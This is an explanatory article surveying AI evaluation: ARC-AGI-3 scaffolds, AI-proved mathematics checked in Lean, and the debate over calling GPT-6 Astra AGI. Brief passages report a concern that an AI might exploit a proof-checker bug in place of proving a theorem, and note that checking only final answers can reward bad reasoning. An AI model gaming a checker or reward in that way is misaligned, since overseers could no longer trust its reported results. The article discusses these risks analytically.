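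In the standard setup, a model sees its earlier moves and any notes it wrote, but loses its private reasoning after every move. In July, OpenAI noticed that this made GPT-5.6 Sol keep working out the same game from scratch. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

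In the standard setup, Astra was like a chess player who writes a short note after each move and forgets every other thought about the game, so its results depended a lot on how well it wrote notes. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the setup that preserved its reasoning state, well above the 62.7% it got at maximum effort in the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for scaffold) points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different setups. In the standard setup, the score still rose by a very large amount, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

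ARC Prize defended its standard setup, saying every company's model should face the same conditions, according to The Decoder. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this minimal support. It now publishes both kinds of score.

Whether a scaffold should count depends on what it adds, and Chollet's formula helps to decide this. A record of the model's own thoughts contains no outside information about the games. The human testers could remember their own thoughts, so the 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. A scaffold that contains strategies for the games should be treated differently, because it adds its designers' prior knowledge.

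Researchers at Duke University built a scaffold after working with a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The designers' strategies evidently suited some games and not others.

The scaffold in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, is harder to classify. It has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and use it to plan. This method is general, with nothing specific to any one game. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the standard setup. When a game scored below 80, the team replayed it at a higher setting and kept the better score, which inflates the result. The public games are also easier than the private ones,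 and anyone can study them. ARC Prize never ranks models on them, and it released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

Even so, the trained network was the same before and after, so much of the ability must already have been there. Work done by a scaffold can also move into the model. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way for outsiders to prompt language models, and OpenAI later trained it into o1, the predecessor of o3. When Astra could run code, it wrote and tested its own game programs, doing much of what Zeng's team had to build a scaffold to do.

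### Training for the test

A high score means less if the developers trained the model on similar puzzles. Anyone can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the test's usual colours for those numbers, even though the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

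To make this harder, ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 and gave the 110 private ones mostly different mechanics. Memorising the public games therefore isn't enough to do well, but practice on thousands of home-made games with hidden rules could still raise a model's score. The test score doesn't show how much of that practice Astra had. The rise from under 1% in spring to nearly 100% in September could reflect a broad improvement, targeted practice or both.

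The offline contests provide a partial check, because they use the most closely guarded games and puzzles and allow no internet access. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner on ARC-AGI-3, a team from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. Nobody could have trained on those exact puzzles, but the contestants built their systems for this test, so their scores are better evidence of how far preparation can go than of general ability.

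Counting actions also captures only part of Chollet's formula, because it measures experience within a game but not the trillions of tokens a language model trained on beforehand. The human testers had a head start too, from decades of life and a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how to measure both head starts in the same units. The results therefore show that Astra learns these games as efficiently as people do, given what each already knows. That matters most to someone who wants to use the system, but it isn't quite what Chollet set out to measure.

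Some researchers follow his definition more literally by starting with an untrained network. CompressARC, which won third place among the 2025 contest papers, trains only on the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize reports that it solved about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC is still an unsolved test of learning from little data if you exclude language models and systems trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

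### Cost, and what a perfect score proves

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. By that comparison, Astra was much more expensive than the human testers, even though it was economical with actions.

This objection has weakened as costs have fallen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that runs a compressed open model offline. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours on four graphics processors, and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on one. Less than two years earlier, o3 cost tens of thousands of dollars per puzzle to reach a similar score on the much easier ARC-AGI-1. High cost limits who can use an ability and how often, but it doesn't mean the ability is absent.

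ARC Prize warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. It repeated the warning when it published Astra's results, but some industry leaders soon called Astra AGI anyway. ARC Prize's reasons are that the games are small, always respond to the same action in the same way, and have a fixed goal, unlike most jobs. It also designs each version around things that current models can't do, so a perfect score shows that they have closed that gap but is little evidence that they have closed others. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can come up with genuinely new ideas. No ARC puzzle has required that so far, because a designer has always chosen the rule in advance.

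## Mathematics, from special provers to general models

Unlike ARC puzzles, whose designers knew the answers in advance, unsolved problems in mathematics have no known answer, but a computer can check a proposed proof line by line. General models took about a year to overtake specialised ones in mathematics.

### Three Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, each worth seven points. According to Scientific American, they must write proofs that can run to several pages, rather than give short numerical answers.

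In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the problems with two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the original AlphaGeometry in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. It combines a deduction engine with a small language model. The engine lists everything that follows from a diagram by fixed rules, and when it gets stuck, the language model suggests something to add to the diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then finds that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so their angles match too. The language model learned to make such suggestions from about 100 million examples that a computer generated from random diagrams.

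AlphaProof worked on the problems outside geometry. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It learned through AlphaZero's loop of search and training, with an accepted proof counting as a win. Together the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

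A year later, general models did better without the translation. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* gives its 2025 score as 35 out of 42, enough for gold, and describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. The programmer Simon Willison found it most notable that the model used no tools. A version of Google's Gemini also scored 35. Google had trained it on extra theorem-proving data and gave it good solutions to earlier problems and some general tips. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* says that human contestants do far more specialised preparation than this. That is true of the tips, but the extra training data makes Gemini's result a slightly less clear example of general ability.

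In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI had scored full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

In chess, by contrast, general models still lose to specialised networks. A likely reason is that a chess engine needs only one kind of calculation, whereas a proof may need an idea from another branch of mathematics, which a broadly trained model is more likely to supply. General models can also write proofs in Lean, the specialised provers' best tool.

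### Learning from checkable answers

AlphaProof and the general models both use reinforcement learning on problems where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Companies rarely publish their exact training methods, but one widely used method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is simple enough to work through by hand.

The model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt i gets a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then weights each attempt by

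$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the batch and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. Some steps in a wrong attempt were probably fine, but good steps appear more often in right attempts, so over many batches they become more likely overall.

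Rare successes count for more. If only one attempt in eight is right, its weight is +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem, so it can find methods that no person has written down. But checking only the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. A pupil who "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, and would earn the same +1.73. A proof also has no final number to compare. Developers can have another model grade it, which is flexible but fallible, or require a proof in Lean, which is much stricter.

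### How Lean checks a proof

In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant, the most popular of its kind among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even. "Even" means equal to some whole number added to itself, so the writer starts by naming the halves r and s, with a = r + r and b = s + s. The writer then proposes r + s as half of the sum and shows that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), which follows by rearranging. Lean turns these steps into a long chain of elementary inferences, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each one follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems. If the writer had proposed r as half of the sum, the last equation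 would not follow and Lean would reject the proof. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a machine wrote the steps.

The kernel does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write the theorem in Lean uses Lean's natural numbers, but those include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The resulting statement is false, so nobody could prove it, but Lean still accepts it as meaningful. The more dangerous mistake is a wrong statement that is easy to prove. For some theorems, a person must read thousands of lines of definitions to rule that out.

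The kernel can also have bugs, and AI systems became good at finding them in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports some concern that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though he has not seen one try this without being asked. He supervised the building of a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that its method never accepts a contradiction. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) adds that the official kernel checked that proof, which also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some trust in the axioms remains, as Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect.

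### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. That is roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems the company had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

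Judging these results requires knowing how many problems the model tried. When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) objected that it had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. The October figures for the later release include the failures and show a success rate of 9%. That is high for research problems, since a mathematician who made progress on one in eleven of them at three hours each would be extraordinary.

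OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error in one had also spoiled the other two, which depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. About 45% of all the manuscripts did, but that code doesn't always cover the main result. By Xena's count, the code does not state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of 290 cases. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

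Memory could explain these results, but this is much less likely than for good scores on textbook puzzles. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. A published solution to an obscure problem can go unnoticed, but this could not have happened with the best-known problems that AI solved in late 2026, because thousands of specialists had been following them for decades.

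### Matrix multiplication and exotic spheres

One of these problems is how quickly a computer can multiply two square matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for n-by-n grids takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large grids can be split into four blocks and multiplied by the same method, so doubling n multiplies the work by only seven, and the exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Researchers then spent decades lowering the exponent to just above 2.37, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

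In October OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by only about 4.8. In November OpenAI published a 111-page proof that no method can do better, along with a partial version that a computer had checked. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2, which would mean that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries. An exponent of 9/4 contradicts that conjecture, so the model did more than fill in the details of what experts already believed. Humans could still understand the method, and within three weeks the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written it up in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

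On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, with no creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

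### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the places where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, but its best-known consequence is about prime numbers. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and li(x) for a standard estimate of that number. The hypothesis implies that for every x above 2,657,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

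The π on the right of the formula is the number 3.14…. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high, which is within the formula's limit of 550. Mathematicians could test such cases one at a time, but they could not show that the limit holds however large the numbers get.

In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis itself. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

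MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. He steered the work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The finished proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which Breitner says AI wrote. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. So Alpöge chose the direction of the work, while Claude supplied at least one key idea and more detailed work than any person could have done. This is weaker evidence that AI can do research independently than OpenAI's results from single prompts, though the problem was much harder.

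Mathematicians certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the grounds:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

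In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Claude helped with the checking too. It wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland used Claude to run his tests. Outsiders' programs gave the same result; without those independent checks, Claude's role would be a concern.

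However, almost nobody understands why the hypothesis is true. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean can certify that a proof is valid, but no program can check whether an explanation is illuminating. Explanation may therefore be an early example of a skill that is harder to learn from checkable rewards.

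### Does the ability carry over?

Mathematical ability carries over well to nearby fields. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from research in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. These were well-defined calculations with definite answers, though, so they have more in common with mathematics than with deciding which experiment is worth doing.

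The evidence about more distant fields is older and mixed. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most that did well at mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some general abilities. Imitation also changed the model's internal workings much more than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that transfer depends on how a model learns mathematics as well as how much it learns, but the experiment used a small model by today's standards.

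Research on choices has found a similar pattern. Mathematical training was associated with better choices between gambles, which require only a small calculation, but reasoning did not reliably reduce the influence of context on which jam a model picked. Members of OpenAI's Olympiad team are more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, they present their gold-level result as evidence that reinforcement learning can handle tasks that are hard to verify. Long proofs in English are harder to grade than numerical answers, but experts nearly always end up agreeing on whether a proof is correct. They reach no such agreement on whether a business strategy or a novel is good.

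Even within mathematics, progress is uneven. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that just touches the curve there meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating such steps produces infinitely many more. This curve has *rank* 1 because a single starting solution generates the rest. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions.

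Finding curves of high rank is very hard, and the record rose only from 28 to 29 between 2006 and 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026. That is quick for the field, but the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The main question is whether ranks have any limit. Breaking the record again would not settle it, because the answer needs a proof, which neither people nor AI systems have found.

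## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A model can prove hard theorems and still fail at ordinary work, so results in mathematics cannot show whether a system is generally intelligent. That question became a public dispute in September 2026, when two of the AI industry's best-known executives said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

### Two announcements and no test

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he would leave it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, then added "I think we're there". He was vaguer elsewhere. *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, by 卜, reports that he said in an interview recorded before the launch that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's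 AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration of AGI, a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Formally declaring AGI would once have had legal consequences, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights to anything that counted as AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026) write in *Pathways to AGI* that leaked documents put the threshold at $100 billion in profits. Brockman told the briefing that the term no longer has any contractual effect, so OpenAI can now use it with few consequences.

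Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted without qualification on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He also said that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's systems. *'AGI Has Arrived'* (Kanchwala) gives the full text of the post, which does not define AGI. When Huang made a similar announcement on a podcast in March, he defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He did not repeat that definition in September, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, and nobody has shown that Astra can do this. OpenAI's launch posts listed test scores and did not use the term AGI, according to The Next Web (2026).

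Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang obviously does, and so does Brockman. That is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make it false, and checking it requires a definition.

### What the definitions ask for

Fletcher and Khan collect several definitions of AGI from AI companies. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's AI chief has described it as the point where AI matches people at all tasks. A system that equals people at 60% of tasks and is worse at the rest would be AGI by Google DeepMind's definition but not by the other two. None of the three specifies whether the comparison is with an average person,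 a professional or the best in the world.

The levels of AGI from Morris and colleagues are more precise about this. Their "Competent" level uses the median skilled adult, so a system's translation is compared with that of people who can translate. Below that is "Emerging", for systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, where they placed ChatGPT in 2023. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Fletcher and Khan like that the levels treat AGI as a path instead of a single threshold, but they note that nobody has settled which tasks count or how to sample them. Astra would probably reach Competent if the list contained mostly written and technical work, but this is less clear if the list had more practical errands.

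Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to fix the list in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they took their tasks from research on how human mental abilities divide up. The result is a profile of ten abilities, each worth 10%, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%:

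| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

GPT-5 had full marks in two abilities but zero for storing long-term memories, a gap its total score doesn't show. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap without fixing it, for example by giving a model a very long transcript to reread. That works for an afternoon's project but much less well for a job that depends on a year's knowledge of the office. These scores are a year older than Astra, but Astra's ARC results show that, at least within a single game, it still depends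 heavily on what its scaffold lets it keep.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, had already taken a different approach by agreeing on a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Ten separate systems would not count. Brundage gave odds of ten to one that AI would manage eight by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. The tasks fall into three levels of difficulty:

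| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making things up; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; build bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a non-expert |
| Best humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

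Only six tasks are below the top level, so a system must complete at least two top-level tasks to reach eight. Roytburg presents the list as making "well-educated adult" concrete, but it is older than that definition and far more demanding. Hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-winning screenplay, and most could not do two of the last four tasks in a lifetime. A system could therefore fail this test and still be more capable than almost everyone.

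The bet could depend on whether a model laughs at the right moments in a film, if the judges decide that AI has passed the tasks meant for the best humans. One of those tasks is checking published proofs, which looks within reach because AI wrote the 17 million lines of Lean in the Riemann proof, though the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20. For another, the judges may have to decide whether a result like the exponent of matrix multiplication is a "scientific discovery" of Nobel calibre.

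### Astra's scores

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. It concludes that no generally accepted test exists and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. Some tests need a body, like Steve Wozniak's, in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Marcus and Brundage left such tasks out of their bet because they didn't want it to depend on progress in hardware.

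The scores that OpenAI did report are very uneven:

| Test | Astra |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (specialist questions) | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench (automating business tasks) | 41.4% |

These percentages don't show where Astra is above or below people, because the tests differ in difficulty. No single person knows enough subjects to get 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, but 41.4% on AutomationBench could well be worse than a careful office worker would do. The AutomationBench score is also the most awkward result for anyone who uses OpenAI's charter definition, because automating business tasks is close to what "economically valuable work" means. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests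 a stricter version of the same idea, in which an AI passes if an employer who has seen its work would hire it without realising it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave Roytburg an example of falling short of this. He asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it did, but he had to supervise it for three hours. An assistant that needs that much supervision for a simple errand has not replaced anybody, though one anecdote about an older model proves little.

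Halperin also proposes an indirect test. If investors expect AI to speed up growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth they expect. An expected jump in growth from 2% to 10% should therefore add about eight points. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, well short of that. This is decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. It is much weaker evidence about whether Astra is general, because a system could handle almost any task and still add little to growth if it were expensive or companies were slow to use it.

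The comparison also has to stick to one system. Soon after the two announcements, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society stresses, the proof came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalised and verified it, though some readers took the solution as support for Brockman and Huang. The hundreds of mathematical results that followed in October also came from an unreleased model.

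### General already, or still missing something

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived about three years before Astra. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, predicting the next word is a single task, like chess, but doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that once a system has mastered it, you can ask the system to do an open-ended set of things.

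One objection is that language is a separate faculty in people. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words but still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not cleanly separate language from reasoning. They can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

He is right that breadth and level of performance are separate, and this removes much of the disagreement. The models of 2023 would attempt almost any task but did many of them badly, which is what "Emerging" means. They can count as general in his sense without being AGI in the sense of matching a typical person on most cognitive tasks. His argument therefore doesn't settle how good Astra is.

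Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made the stronger claim in a *Nature* comment in February 2026, seven months before Astra. They argue that current models already have human-level general intelligence, and that critics hold machines to standards no person could meet. A person can be generally intelligent without being perfect, knowing every field, or thinking the way other people do. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of conversations, more often than they chose the actual humans.

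The point about double standards is good. The experiment is weaker support, because the conversations lasted about five minutes and tested whether a model could sound like a person. Few employers would rely on such a test, and passing it would not have helped GPT-4.5 run Claudius's shop. The comment is more persuasive against people who treat a single failure as proof that a model has no intelligence than against people who can point to whole kinds of work that models do badly.

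Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read less, yet it would learn and reason better. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning, and language models do badly by that standard because they train on trillions of tokens. But Bach's standard concerns how a system acquired its abilities, while an employer or a patient mostly cares what it can do now. His standard is also higher than any human could meet.

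Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is close to praise, because Goertzel is an expert, and a system that could do everything an expert can, but faster, would be well beyond a typical human. The complaint about creativity is stronger against Astra than against AI in general. OpenAI's unreleased model found an exponent of matrix multiplication that contradicted what many experts expected, which is hard to describe as uncreative, but that result isn't evidence about Astra.

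### Why there may be no single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject an assumption that all these positions share, that a machine can be below or above "human level". They accept the usual idea that general intelligence means achieving many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they argue that there is no correct way to list or weigh those goals and environments, so any overall score is arbitrary.

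A small example shows the problem. Suppose there are only three kinds of task. An AI scores 10, 4 and 2, and a person scores 5 on each. The overall score is the weighted sum

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where s is the score on each kind of task and w is its weight. With equal weights, the AI gets 16/3, or about 5.3, and beats the person's 5. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, it gets 2 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 4.4 and loses. If the last two weights are equal, the AI wins whenever the first kind of task counts for more than 2/7 of the total, or about 29%. Nothing about the AI or the person can tell you whether 29% is too much. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten abilities the same weight, which is a reasonable choice but still a choice. A model that was perfect at nine abilities and had no long-term memory would score 90% on their profile, and it would be of little use in a job that depends on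 remembering clients.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler environments. But the weights depend on which reference machine is used, and that choice is also arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. Their main example is image classifiers. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on such altered images, with labels that look wrong to people, and it still learned to classify ordinary photographs. The network had evidently learned real patterns that people can't see, which counts against critics who have taken such mistakes as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Optical illusions fool humans too, but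 people don't generally treat them as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

So one bizarre mistake does not refute a claim of generality, nor, by the same reasoning, does one brilliant result establish it, such as a high IQ test score or a perfect run on the ARC games. This seems right, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel are talking about errors "on their own". Failing more than half of a varied set of business tasks is a weakness across a whole area of work, more like being bad at arithmetic than falling for an illusion. An isolated blind spot can also matter a lot in practice if people can find and exploit it, as they did with KataGo.

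They also object that it is anthropocentric to judge intelligence by the tasks that people happen to be good at. Humans would do badly, for example, if dolphins judged them by echolocation. That is a sensible warning for a general theory of minds, but it matters less here, because someone who asks whether AI could take over a person's work or make better decisions than a person has already chosen human tasks as the standard.

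### How well one number predicts

One reply is that a single scale can be useful even if it is partly arbitrary. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, with a single underlying factor accounting for much of the variation. Those models are now old, but Epoch AI again found a large common factor in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in November 2025. The second-largest factor distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision, a pattern typical of Claude at the time.

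This is a real problem for the view that scores on different tasks are largely unrelated. A model that is much better than another at law exams is very likely also better at chemistry. This is probably partly because developers improve models in ways that help with almost everything, such as using more computing power and more data.

Still, a scale that ranks models against each other may not work for ranking them against people. Suppose three successive models score 4, 7 and 10 at mathematics, and 1, 2 and 3 at office work. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single number is enough to compare the models on both. But a person who scores 5 at both doesn't fit anywhere on that scale, because the newest model scores twice as high as the person at mathematics and clearly lower at office work.

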